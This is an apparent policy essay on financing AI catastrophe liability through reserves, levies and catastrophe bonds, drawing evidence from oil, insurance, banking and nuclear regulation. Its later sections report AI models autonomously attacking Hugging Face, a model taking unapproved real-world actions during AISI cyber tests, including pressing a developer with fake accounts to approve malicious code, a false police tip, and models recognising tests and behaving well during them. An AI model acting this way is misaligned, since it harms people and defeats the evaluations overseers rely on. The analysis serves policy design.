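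With a single threshold, developers also save money on the reserve only if they lower their scores enough to cross it. If the duty starts at a score of 30, a developer that goes from 29 to 10 saves nothing, and neither does one that goes from 80 to 40. A reserve that grew steadily with the score would give all developers a reason to improve, and one at 30 would gain less by cheating.

Near-miss triggers have a similar problem, because a developer can avoid the cost either by preventing near misses or by not looking for them. If reporting that a model escaped its test environment costs a company $2 billion a year, the company has a strong reason to keep poor records.

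### Shareholders, managers and founders

Shavell's model counts only the assets that victims could collect, but shareholders can lose more than that. If a developer has $100 billion of assets and investors value it at $400 billion, most of its value comes from profits it hasn't made yet. A catastrophe that destroyed the company would cost its shareholders the full $400 billion, so the precaution would be worth $1.2 billion a year to them, and they should want the company to take it. Krudy reported that the November 2026 share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, which gives its shareholders more than enough to lose to want the precaution.

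This is one reason Trout doubts that being judgment-proof is the main problem for the largest developers. It doesn't help victims, who can't collect profits that will never be made. It also assumes that the company would not survive, that managers do what is best for shareholders, and that they estimate the risk correctly.

Managers often stay for only a few years. At a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, a manager who stays for three years has a 98.5 per cent chance of leaving before a catastrophe happens. By skipping the precaution, the manager can report an extra $3 billion of profit. Even if the developer could pay the whole $1,000 billion, a later manager would most likely be in charge when the bill came. Under the risk-priced levy, the first manager would have to report an extra $9 billion in charges over the same three years to save that $3 billion.

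Founders may also be too optimistic. Suppose the developer's founder believes the risk is only a tenth of the true figure, so that the precaution would cut it from 0.05 per cent to 0.02 per cent. Even with the full $1,000 billion at stake, the founder would see a saving of only $0.3 billion and refuse to take the precaution. Under the levy, the founder's opinion hardly matters because the agency sets the price. This is an advantage only if the agency's estimate is better than the founder's. It might be, because, as Trout argues, the developer willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

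Competitive pressure to skip a precaution is harder to correct with a price. Suppose the $1 billion precaution also delays a model by a month, and the developer loses $4 billion of business to its rivals. The precaution then costs the developer $5 billion, so a $3 billion discount is not enough. The cost to society is still about $1 billion, since most of the lost business goes to other companies. Trout argues that fair premiums alone would not change such a decision, and neither would an asset requirement. An insurer or regulator would have to require every developer to take the precaution, so that none could gain customers by skipping it.

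Startups that are running out of money are the hardest case. Trout describes work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who find that firms whose main fear is going bust through poor sales take even less care than Shavell's model predicts. A startup with six months of cash left has little reason to worry about a 0.5 per cent risk. Making it fund a reserve would bring bankruptcy closer, so a regulator that wanted the startup to take a precaution would do better to require that precaution directly.

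### Separating timing from pricing

The original example shows how much the date of payment matters when pricing is held constant. The table gives the yearly saving from the precaution for a developer with $100 billion, assuming that a risk-priced levy replaces the developer's liability and a flat levy is added to that liability.

| When the developer pays | The charge ignores its risk | The charge follows its risk |
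|---|---|---|
| Every year | About $0.3 billion | $3 billion |
| Only after a catastrophe | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

If the amount a developer must pay doesn't depend on how risky its work is, paying early makes almost no difference to how careful it is. Early payment does keep the money available for victims, and a refundable reserve also prevents the developer from giving away the money it stands to lose.

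Risk pricing gives a developer a much stronger incentive to be careful, but only if the developer pays before the catastrophe. Afterwards, an agency could bill a reckless developer $1,000 billion and a careful one $400 billion, but if each had only $100 billion, it would collect at most that amount from either. If a developer could pay the whole bill, the date of payment would not matter to well-informed shareholders. It could still matter a great deal to a manager who planned to leave in three years, or to a founder who was sure nothing would go wrong.

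## What other industries show about timing and risk

In theory, collecting money early protects victims but does little for safety unless riskier firms also pay more. The timing or size of payments for failures has changed for oil drillers, petrol stations, insurers, banks and nuclear operators, and economists have measured some of the results. Most of these changes altered several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from timing.

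### A bond for every driller in Texas

When an oil well stops producing, its owner has to plug it with cement to keep it from leaking into groundwater. Many small Texas drillers went out of business without doing so. Fining them did not help much. According to Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, the state could not collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed on oil and gas companies in 2001 and 2002, usually because the company had closed and had no assets.

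In 2001 Texas passed a law that made every oil and gas producer post a bond. Until then, producers with clean records could pay $100 a year instead, and about three-quarters of licence renewals used that option. The new bond was $2 for each foot of well depth, or a flat $25,000 for up to ten wells, with higher flat rates for larger operators. Almost all producers bought the bond from a surety company. Sureties typically charged 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond's value a year, but could charge more than 10 or 15 per cent if a producer was short of money or had a poor safety record. For a $25,000 bond, a safe producer might pay $500 a year and a risky one $3,750.

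Boomhower (2019) studied the effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so producers that had to comply early should have been similar to those that had to comply later. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, shows the share of producers that left the industry each year. It covers firms that were already producing before 1997.

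| Year starting in March | All producers | Smallest fifth | Largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9.2% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| 2002, when the bond took effect | 14.9% | 28.3% | 7.1% |
| 2003 | 5.5% | 8.4% | 4.3% |

The bond drove out small producers and had almost no effect on whether large ones stayed. Some of the producers that left would probably have left soon anyway, which may partly explain why so few left in 2003. Boomhower also compared Texas producers with producers in Louisiana, in case something had affected the whole oil industry in 2002. By that comparison, the bond raised the yearly exit rate in Texas by 7.5 percentage points.

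Pollution fell too. Departing producers left behind about 16 unplugged wells a month before the bond and about 3 afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that this drop came from small drillers, while large ones showed no meaningful change. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active rigs, or by 51 per cent with Louisiana as the comparison. These figures are the least certain, because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could compare only whole states before and after the law.

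This is good evidence that making firms arrange the money beforehand can reduce harm. It is weaker evidence about timing alone, because the sureties also charged risky producers more. Part of the improvement came from a change in who ran the wells. In the year the bond took effect, 12.8 per cent of the smaller producers' best leases passed to another operator, compared with 3.9 per cent in the surrounding years. Most of the production that smaller producers lost moved to larger firms with better records.

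### Too little money, and a way around the bond

The Texas bonds changed who drilled, but they were far too small to pay for the clean-up. A $25,000 bond could cover ten wells, while plugging a single well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Texas had nearly 8,900 wells whose owners had gone bankrupt or no longer existed. Across the 15 states that produce nearly all American oil and gas, ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* found that the money set aside covered less than 2 per cent of a projected $151.3 billion in clean-up costs.

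An AI reserve could turn out the same way. A $2 billion insurance requirement might push reckless developers out of the market and still cover only 2 per cent of a $100 billion catastrophe.

Large oil companies can also sell old wells to buyers that may never pay to plug them. In work summarised by the NBER, Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 per cent of wells change operators in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tend to go to smaller firms. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that changed operators were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later. The gap was roughly 9 points for wells that passed from large firms to small ones.

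Not all of these sales are attempts to avoid paying for cleanup, since small firms often have lower costs and can keep a poor well producing for longer. Still, some states have acted to prevent wells from being abandoned. New Mexico has tightened its rules on selling wells to poorly funded operators and now requires $150,000 for each well at high risk of abandonment, according to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

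An AI developer could do something similar by selling an old model to a company with few assets. A reserve law would have to keep the original developer liable, or make the buyer fund the same reserve before the sale.

### Fuel tanks and the price of risk

Petrol stations keep their fuel in underground tanks, which can leak into drinking water. Federal rules make the owners show, before any leak, that they could pay for a clean-up and compensate anyone they harm. Most do this through private insurance or a state fund, according to the EPA (2014). Private insurers commonly charge more for a tank that is likely to leak, whereas government programmes rarely do.

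In the 1990s Michigan closed its state fund and left owners to buy private insurance. Indiana and Illinois kept the government in charge of clean-ups, according to the R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation*. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used Michigan's switch to test whether risk-based prices make owners more careful, and found that the switch cut leaks by more than 20 per cent. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which saved about $400 million at an average of $125,000 per clean-up.

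This is the closest thing in other industries to a direct test of a flat charge against a risk-priced one. Owners arranged cover in advance under both systems, so earlier payment can't explain the drop. An owner had little financial reason to replace a rusting tank under the state fund, but could save on premiums by replacing it once a private insurer set the price.

The result has two weaknesses. Michigan switched because its fund was in financial trouble, and it may have made other changes for the same reason. Owners with private insurance also have a reason not to report a small leak if doing so could raise their premium, so the true fall in leaks may be smaller than the recorded one.

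Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines after a leak do not work on small firms, which can declare bankruptcy, and that firms ignore safety rules when regulators can't check on everyone. They argue that an insurer can succeed where both fail because it collects money before any leak and can vary the price. Boomhower describes their evidence as a fall in leaks in seven states that began requiring private insurance, but warns that the data cover whole states and so show little about how individual firms responded.

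### Premiums that banks stopped paying

American banks pay premiums into a federal fund that protects depositors when a bank fails. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, has charged riskier banks higher premiums since 1993. But the law at the time stopped it from charging healthy banks once the fund had reached its target, so from 1996 to 2006 more than 90 per cent of banks paid nothing and couldn't earn a discount by becoming safer.

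The fund was also too small for the crisis that followed. By the end of 2009 it had a deficit of about $21 billion, and the FDIC made banks pay three years of premiums in advance to keep it supplied with cash. The FDIC therefore collected much of the money during the crisis, although the scheme was meant to collect it beforehand.

George Shoukry's study of changes in these premiums also found avoidance, which is a risk with any charge set by a published formula. If an AI levy depended on the size of a training run, for example, developers might split one large run into several smaller ones.

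The case for filling a bank fund early therefore rests partly on theory, such as Oosthuizen and Zalla's model. The large fall in bank failures they report was calculated, not observed in real banks, and the calculation assumes a policymaker who can see how much risk each bank is taking.

### Insurers that grew before they failed

When guaranty funds bill the surviving insurers for a failure, each survivor's share depends on its size, not its risk. A struggling insurer can therefore take risks and leave other companies to cover the losses if it fails.

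Bohn and Hall (1999), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, looked for signs of this in 135 property and casualty insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995. A failing insurer needs cash, and the easiest way to get it is to sell more policies, because customers pay premiums before they make claims. More than 35 per cent of the failed insurers had increased their premium income by over half, after inflation, in the two years before they failed. Growth this fast was less than half as common among 540 solvent insurers of similar size.

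The kind of insurance the failed insurers sold fits this explanation, because policies with slow claims, such as car liability, suit an insurer that is trying to delay failure. Failed insurers that had grown fast raised the share of their business in these policies from 31 to 70 per cent, while solvent insurers that grew just as fast raised theirs only from 45 to 48 per cent.

Fast growth was also less common among failed insurers in states with more examiners per company. The effect was modest. Having 10 per cent more examiners was associated with about a 2 per cent lower chance of fast growth.

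Bohn and Hall admit that all this might have happened without guaranty funds. Christopher McGhee, an investment banking executive who commented on the paper, suggested that many people buying car insurance want only the cheapest policy and have never heard of guaranty funds. About half the states barred agents from telling customers about the funds. David Scharfstein, an economist, added that many companies outside insurance also expand quickly and then go bankrupt, but the pattern in states with more examiners convinced him that the failed insurers had taken excessive risks.

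We can't learn from the study whether collecting the money earlier would have helped, because nearly every insurer faced the same system. Its warning about failing firms is still useful for AI. A developer running out of cash could release a model early, collect subscriptions for a year, and leave its rivals to pay any later damages. A retrospective charge wouldn't stop this unless someone inspected the developer while it was still in business.

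### Insurers that retreated from the bill

Surviving insurers also react to having to help pay for another insurer's failure. *Insurance Guaranty Funds* (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) examines 48 failures of home insurers between 2000 and 2016. It compares how much business each healthy insurer wrote in states where it would have to help pay for a failure with how much it wrote in states where it would not.

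Healthy insurers cut their premiums written in the exposed states by 6.5 per cent relative to the others once a rival was in visible trouble, and by 10.5 per cent after it had formally failed. Selling less could let an insurer owe less or pay later, because its share of the bill depended on its sales just before the failure and the yearly limit on its payments depended on its current sales.

A hurricane that ruins one insurer might lead others to cut back for reasons other than the bill, so Abramson and colleagues ran several checks. Insurers also made cuts after failures unrelated to the weather, such as those caused by bad accounting. The cuts were more than twice as large in states that did not let insurers recover part of the bill through lower taxes. In neighbouring postcode areas separated by a state border, insurers cancelled policies at a rate 1.1 percentage points higher on the side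 where they faced a bill, compared with a normal rate of 5.7 per cent.

New York offers the best evidence on timing, because its fund collects money before any insurer fails. A failure had no significant effect on how much business healthy insurers wrote there. In the other affected states, healthy insurers wrote 9.6 per cent less business when a rival was in trouble and 15.3 per cent less after it failed. New York is only one state, and its insurance market may differ in other ways, but the contrast is what one would expect if charging insurers after a failure caused them to write less business.

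The result casts some doubt on Friedman's hope that a similar shared charge would make AI developers monitor their rivals. Abramson and colleagues did not measure monitoring, but the insurers they studied responded more cheaply, by doing less business wherever they would be charged. AI developers might likewise stop selling in a state or country that imposed a shared charge. A federal charge would be harder to avoid, because few developers could afford to give up the whole American market.

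When insurers retreat from home insurance, the result is clearly bad because families lose cover just after a disaster. A similar retreat by AI companies might be partly good. Some supporters of the charge would welcome it if rivals trained fewer risky models for fear of a shared bill. But a charge based on revenue would discourage safe and dangerous products equally.

### Banks that expected a rescue

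The likelihood that a government will rescue a firm can undermine any of these schemes. This effect is hard to measure because the banks that expect a rescue are usually the largest and differ from others in many ways.

In October 2006 the Canadian rating agency DBRS began to include the chance of government support in its bank ratings, so some banks' ratings changed although their finances had not. *The Ex-Ante Versus Ex-Post Effect of Public Guarantees*, by Damar, Gropp and Mordel, used this change to compare banks that were more and less likely to receive support. In calm times, banks with a better chance of rescue took more risk. During the financial crisis, however, they increased their risk less than banks that expected no help.

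Evidence from Germany supports the same conclusion for calm times. In 2001 the German government and the European Commission agreed to end state guarantees for savings banks. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) found that the savings banks then dropped their riskiest borrowers.

For AI, the calm years matter most, because that is when a developer decides how much to spend on precautions. The crisis result is a reason not to rule out every rescue, though, because a developer that has just caused a catastrophe and expects no help may gamble on a risky new model to save itself, much like the failing insurers.

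### How the nuclear industry came to police itself

The best-known example of companies monitoring each other is American nuclear power. In 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experienced staff, many of them from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and doesn't publish the grades, but it discusses them with the utilities' chief executives, who dislike ranking last.

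The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can be tough on utilities. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already criticised the plant, and after the shutdown it told the utility's board that senior management was to blame. The company's top two executives soon left.

The utilities also set up a mutual insurer, now called NEIL, in 1980. It requires its members to belong to INPO and uses INPO's grades in setting premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more. Trout and Dattani want something similar for AI. Safety did improve, with a typical reactor going from several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

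It is much less clear that shared liability was responsible. At the time of Three Mile Island, operators could already be charged retrospective premiums for each other's accidents, but only up to $5 million per reactor, which was trivial compared with the hundreds of millions a plant was worth. Congress raised the limit to $63 million only in 1988, when INPO had been inspecting plants for eight years.

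The utilities had more to fear from the public and the government. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard history of INPO, takes its title from the industry's belief that another bad accident anywhere could close every plant. Rees also stresses that INPO's threats worked because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stood behind them. The commission tightened its own rules after the accident, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from INPO.

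Three Mile Island also cost its owner far more than it cost the public. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, many times what insurers paid to the public, and the owner had only $300 million of insurance for it. NEIL covers this kind of loss, including damage to members' own plants and the cost of buying replacement electricity. The precautions a utility takes to protect its reactor also protect its neighbours.

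AI developers have less of this self-interest. If a model helped someone attack a power grid, the model would still work afterward, and most of the direct damage would fall on other people. An AI mutual would therefore have to insure harm to outsiders from the start. Fear of a general shutdown could still unite developers, as it united the utilities, but only if they believed a government would order one.

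### Would the same thing happen with AI?

Texas had more than 5,000 oil and gas producers in 2001. When small producers left, others took over their wells and the state's output hardly changed. But if a reserve requirement drove out one of five frontier developers, customers would lose a fifth of their choices.

The bond also worked because small producers caused most of the problems. Boomhower calculated that the smallest firms, which together accounted for 20 per cent of production, left almost all of the abandoned wells and committed 95 per cent of the rule violations. In AI, the best-known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That may be because large developers test and report more, but they also build the most capable models. A bond that mostly removes companies with little money would do much less good in AI, where the rich ones may be the most dangerous.

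Insurers could price coverage for fuel tanks because tanks leak often. The Cato Institute cites an official estimate of 6,300 new leaks a year in the United States, which is enough for an insurer to learn which kinds of tank fail and charge accordingly. No AI catastrophe of the size these reserves are meant for has happened, so insurers can't use past claims to judge which developers are more likely to cause one.

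Because AI catastrophes would be so rare, it would also be almost impossible to tell whether a scheme was working. Suppose risk-based premiums cut the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent, the same one-fifth reduction they achieved for leaks in Michigan. The average gap between catastrophes would rise from 200 years to 250. Michigan could see the benefit in its loss record in eight years, but a government would have to run the AI scheme for many centuries to see it.

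AI also changes faster than the things in these studies. A tank that was sound last year is probably sound this year, so an annual premium based on its age and design is reasonably accurate. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a new model may have dangerous capabilities that the old one lacked, so an insurer would have to reassess the risk with each major release.

The size of the loss also makes the comparison harder. A surety can cover a well that costs $150,000 to plug, and an insurer can survive thousands of separate leaks at $125,000 each, but neither could pay a single $100 billion claim. The insurer in the Michigan study could also correct its prices after a bad year, whereas an AI insurer's first big claim might bankrupt it before it had the chance.

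We can therefore learn almost nothing from these studies' percentages about how much safer AI would become. The behaviour behind them applies more readily to AI, because AI developers share the incentives it depends on. A company close to failure has little to lose by gambling, in any industry. A company that can hand a future bill to a weaker one will be tempted to do so. If the price never changes with the risk, a company has little reason to spend money on reducing that risk.

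Data on smaller incidents might make up for some of the missing data. Insurers could count how often a developer's models break out of a test or enter an outside system, and charge more when this happens often. Evidence from Texas slightly supports this approach, because routine violations and the much rarer blowouts both fell after the bond requirement. But Texas inspectors already knew that careless drilling could lead to either, while nobody yet knows whether a developer with few break-outs is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

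## Whether triggers work when they are needed

A payout trigger can fail to release money after a real catastrophe, so that victims get nothing although the money exists, or it can release the money when nothing serious has happened. Insurers call the chance of such a mismatch basis risk. A danger trigger can likewise fail to make a dangerous developer fund a reserve, or it can make a safe developer fund one.

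### Three ways to release the money

Catastrophe bonds can pay according to the actual loss, a measured physical event, or the losses of a whole industry. Reti and Weil consider a version of each for AI.

With an actual-loss trigger, investors pay what the covered party lost. For an AI developer, that would be the damages a court awarded. This payout is accurate, but victims have to wait for the court, and investors may not know for years whether they will get their money back.

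A measured-event trigger, also called a parametric trigger, pays when a measurement, such as the air pressure at the centre of a hurricane, passes a set level. For AI, Reti and Weil give the example of a system that autonomously gains access to resources above a certain threshold. Payment can be fast because nobody has to add up the damage first, but someone has to choose in advance a measurement that reliably indicates a catastrophe.

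An index trigger releases money when losses across the industry exceed a set amount. For AI, this would avoid arguments about which developer was at fault, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused.

The choice of trigger also affects how careful a developer is. Suppose a bond covers court awards of up to $1 billion, and shutting a model down quickly would cut the damage from $900 million to $300 million. The whole $600 million saving would go to the bond's investors, and none to the developer. If the bond instead paid a fixed $300 million once a model entered a power company's control system, the developer would owe the other $600 million if it didn't shut the model down quickly, so it would have a good reason to do so.

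This advantage disappears if the developer can influence the measurement. A government that buys hurricane cover can't change the air pressure in a storm, but an AI developer usually keeps the logs that would show what its model did. The developer could be quick to report an event that triggers a payout from investors.

| Payout trigger | Speed | Accuracy | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-awarded damages | Usually years | High, if victims can prove their case | Weak, because investors pay for extra damage up to the limit |
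| Measured event | Days or weeks | Depends on how closely the measurement follows the harm | Stronger, if the developer cannot influence the measurement |
| Industry loss index | Probably months | Reasonable for the industry, poor for one developer's victims | Weak, because developers share the result |

Reti and Weil suggest that charging riskier developers a higher coupon would offset some of the weakness of an index.

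### The pandemic that qualified late

The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 because money had arrived slowly during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The facility had a cash fund and, from 2017, up to $425 million of insurance for the world's poorest countries. Investors and insurers provided the cover, and donor countries paid the premiums.

According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak had to meet all of these conditions before the insurance paid:

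- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- there had been at least 250 cases
- at least 250 people had died in countries that the World Bank lends to
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20 per cent of the cases
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths
- cases in the bank's borrowing countries were growing exponentially

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The outbreak easily passed the thresholds for cases and deaths, but the 12-week wait did not end until 23 March, according to Artemis, a trade publication that covers catastrophe bonds. The growth condition then required two weeks of data, from 31 March to 13 April. On 17 April AIR Worldwide, the firm that checked the conditions, reported that the outbreak had met them all. On 27 April the facility divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of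 about $3 million each, and it had transferred all of it by 30 September.

The sum was less than half of the $425 million because only one of the two classes of cover, worth $150 million, could be paid out in full for a coronavirus outbreak. The other, worth $275 million, was mainly for influenza, and only 16.67 per cent of it could go to a coronavirus outbreak.

The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) called the facility slow and late. The World Bank fairly points out that when the outbreak met the conditions for a payout, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62 per cent of the world total. But those countries were doing very little testing. Protective equipment is most useful before patients arrive, and the facility did not let countries spend the money on preparing for an outbreak.

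The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 is a clearer example of basis risk. It killed more than 2,000 people, but the insurance paid nothing because too few people died in a second country. The cash fund gave $50 million for the same outbreak and could send money within days of approval by the committee that controlled it. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it ended in July 2020.

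Each of the facility's conditions sounds reasonable, but an outbreak had to meet all of them. Suppose an AI bond also has six independent conditions, and a real catastrophe has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each one. The bond would then pay after only about 74 per cent of catastrophes.

### Two hurricanes in Jamaica

Jamaica bought $150 million of hurricane cover through a World Bank catastrophe bond in 2024. The bond divides the area around the island into 19 boxes, each with its own air pressure threshold. If a storm's central pressure is below a box's threshold when the storm crosses that box, Jamaica gets 30 to 100 per cent of the money, with more for stronger storms.

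In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl crossed six of the boxes, but its central pressure was not low enough in any of them to trigger a payout (Insurance Journal, 2024). Conor Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that the bond would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or its central pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

The Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) took the lack of a payout after Hurricane Beryl as a sign of bad design, since the government had declared the whole island a disaster area. Meenan argues that this was not basis risk. Jamaica had bought cover for storms expected about once in 42 years, and Beryl was only about its fifth most damaging storm in 25 years. Jamaica's Ministry of Finance (2024) said the same week that the bond covered landfall by a Category 5 or very intense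 Category 4 hurricane.

Meenan is probably right, partly because Jamaica had other money. Beryl cost the government between $85 million and $200 million. A regional insurance pool paid $26.9 million, and the government could have borrowed another $207 million under a credit line it had arranged beforehand. Victims of an AI catastrophe that narrowly missed a bond's threshold might have no other money to draw on.

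The bond worked as planned when Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025. Nine days after landfall, the calculation agent confirmed that Jamaica would get the full $150 million, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). The regional pool paid nearly $92 million more (World Bank, 2025). The bond's main benefit was speed, since it covered less than 2 per cent of the roughly $8.8 billion in physical damage.

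In *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, the actuary Xuan You describes the bargain as accepting basis risk in exchange for a fast, rules-based payout. Jamaica could reduce that risk by choosing easier thresholds, but investors would charge more. Its new bond, issued in May 2026, has a 3.86 per cent chance of paying out each year, compared with 2.34 per cent for the old one, although different firms modelled the two bonds.

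The agent could work quickly because it used the storm's path and pressure as published by the US National Hurricane Center, which the World Bank (2025) names as its source. The center has no stake in the bond and would have tracked the storm anyway. AI has no equivalent, because nobody outside the developers routinely measures what their models do.

### An official decides

A government could let an official declare that a catastrophe has happened, which would avoid having to choose a measurement. Switzerland's experience with Credit Suisse suggests that this approach can be very fast but leave the outcome uncertain for years.

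Credit Suisse had sold about 16.5 billion Swiss francs of Additional Tier 1 bonds, which pay interest in normal times but which the bank can cancel if it reaches a point of distress defined in the contract. On 19 March 2023, as UBS agreed to take over the failing bank, the Swiss regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all the bonds. The government had amended an emergency ordinance that day to give FINMA this power. Shareholders still received something from UBS, which made the bondholders angrier.

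About 3,000 complainants challenged the write-off order and won the first ruling. The Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) concludes that the contract's condition for a write-off had not been met because Credit Suisse still had enough capital. The state's support had only given the bank liquidity, meaning cash to meet withdrawals. The court also found the amendment to the ordinance unconstitutional.

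FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal the ruling. According to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, the Federal Supreme Court has suspended the ruling in the meantime, so the bonds remain worthless. The dispute was still going on when Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* appeared in autumn 2026, more than three years after the order.

A bond can be cancelled without paying anyone, but an AI fund would have to pay victims, and investors could ask a court to freeze the money first. If victims had already received $500 million when a court ruled that the official was wrong to declare a catastrophe, the government would probably have to repay the investors, since it could hardly take the money back from the victims. A law passed before the catastrophe, naming the official and the grounds for a declaration, would be much harder to challenge than a power created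 in response to it.

### Proving that a model was responsible

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face worked out quite quickly that it was dealing with an AI agent. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours. But the company did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was one that anyone can download.

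Hugging Face's chief executive suspected that a frontier developer was behind the attack because the agent was so sophisticated, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face learned only the following week that the developer was OpenAI, The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) reports. OpenAI says its own security team had noticed the unusual activity, and it publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. A developer that expected an admission to cost it billions of dollars might be slower to come forward. If a criminal had run a downloaded model on private computers, the model's developer might not have known that its model was involved.

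Several models can also contribute to one attack. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, OpenAI blamed a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Both belonged to OpenAI, so the involvement of more than one model did not change which company was responsible. If one had belonged to Google, each company could have argued that the other's model did the decisive part.

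People also disagree about how much humans are to blame. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by The Korea Times, objects to describing the models as acting on their own, because people had decided to switch off safeguards and told the models to look for complex ways to attack. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in the same article, calls the attack almost entirely self-directed. If a bond covered only "autonomous" attacks, a court dispute over this question could delay the payout.

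In another case, the developer and the tester were separate organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unapproved actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic had built the model, but AISI had deliberately connected it to the internet, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. If the harm had been serious, a court might have split the blame between a company and a government.

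A comment on AI Frontiers, where Reti and Weil published their proposal, raises harder cases. An AI system might trick a person into helping it, or give someone access to a biological weapon that the person then uses. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. Suppose a criminal uses a model to plan an attack on a power grid that causes $10 billion in damage. If investigators think the criminal had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding without the model, the model probably did not make the difference, and the bond pays nothing. At 40 per cent the bond pays in full, yet nobody could estimate the chance precisely enough to justify such a large difference in payment.

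A contract could soften this by paying in proportion to the difference the model made. If the criminals would have had a 60 per cent chance of success without the model, the contract would release 40 per cent of the money. It could also require only that the model "materially contributed", as California's definition of catastrophic risk does. That would help victims, but criminals may soon use AI for nearly everything, and investors would want to know how large a contribution counts.

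Better evidence would help with any of these rules. Trout and colleagues want governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents, and want insurers to encourage or require forensic reports before settling major claims. Investigators would still need the developer's logs, so a reserve law should probably require developers to keep them and hand them over after an incident.

### How long an incident can stay hidden

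Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and two months passed before anyone detected and reported it. If developers had to set money aside only after a near miss, a similar delay could leave the model responsible out of date before its developer owed anything.

People would notice a large power cut immediately, but they might take much longer to discover that a model had helped cause it. Suppose a catastrophe bond expires on 31 August 2028. An attack happens on 10 July, but investigators don't discover the model's involvement until 10 September, after the investors have got their money back. The contract could cover any attack during the bond's term, as long as someone reported the model's involvement within two years. Investors would then have to wait two years longer for their money, and would charge for the delay.

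Developers can search their own records. To check whether it had missed any break-ins like the four it disclosed in September, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring about the method, but outsiders have to trust that Anthropic searched the right transcripts for the right things.

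### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests avoid some of these problems, because the tester knows which model is involved and sees the result straight away. But a test is a useful danger trigger only if a model behaves in the test as it would in real use.

In December 2026 AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Testers can therefore rarely rule out that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, although the figure does not show how often this happened.

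Suppose one in ten new models is dangerous, and a developer must fund a $10 billion reserve if its model fails a test. The test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe ones. A model that passes then has only about a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous, so it is reasonable not to require a reserve from its developer. Now suppose 80 per cent of dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it. The test then catches only 18 per cent of dangerous models, and a model that passes has an 8.8 per cent chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the 10 per cent chance before the test. Most developers of dangerous models would not have to fund a reserve, even if no developer had cheated on the test.

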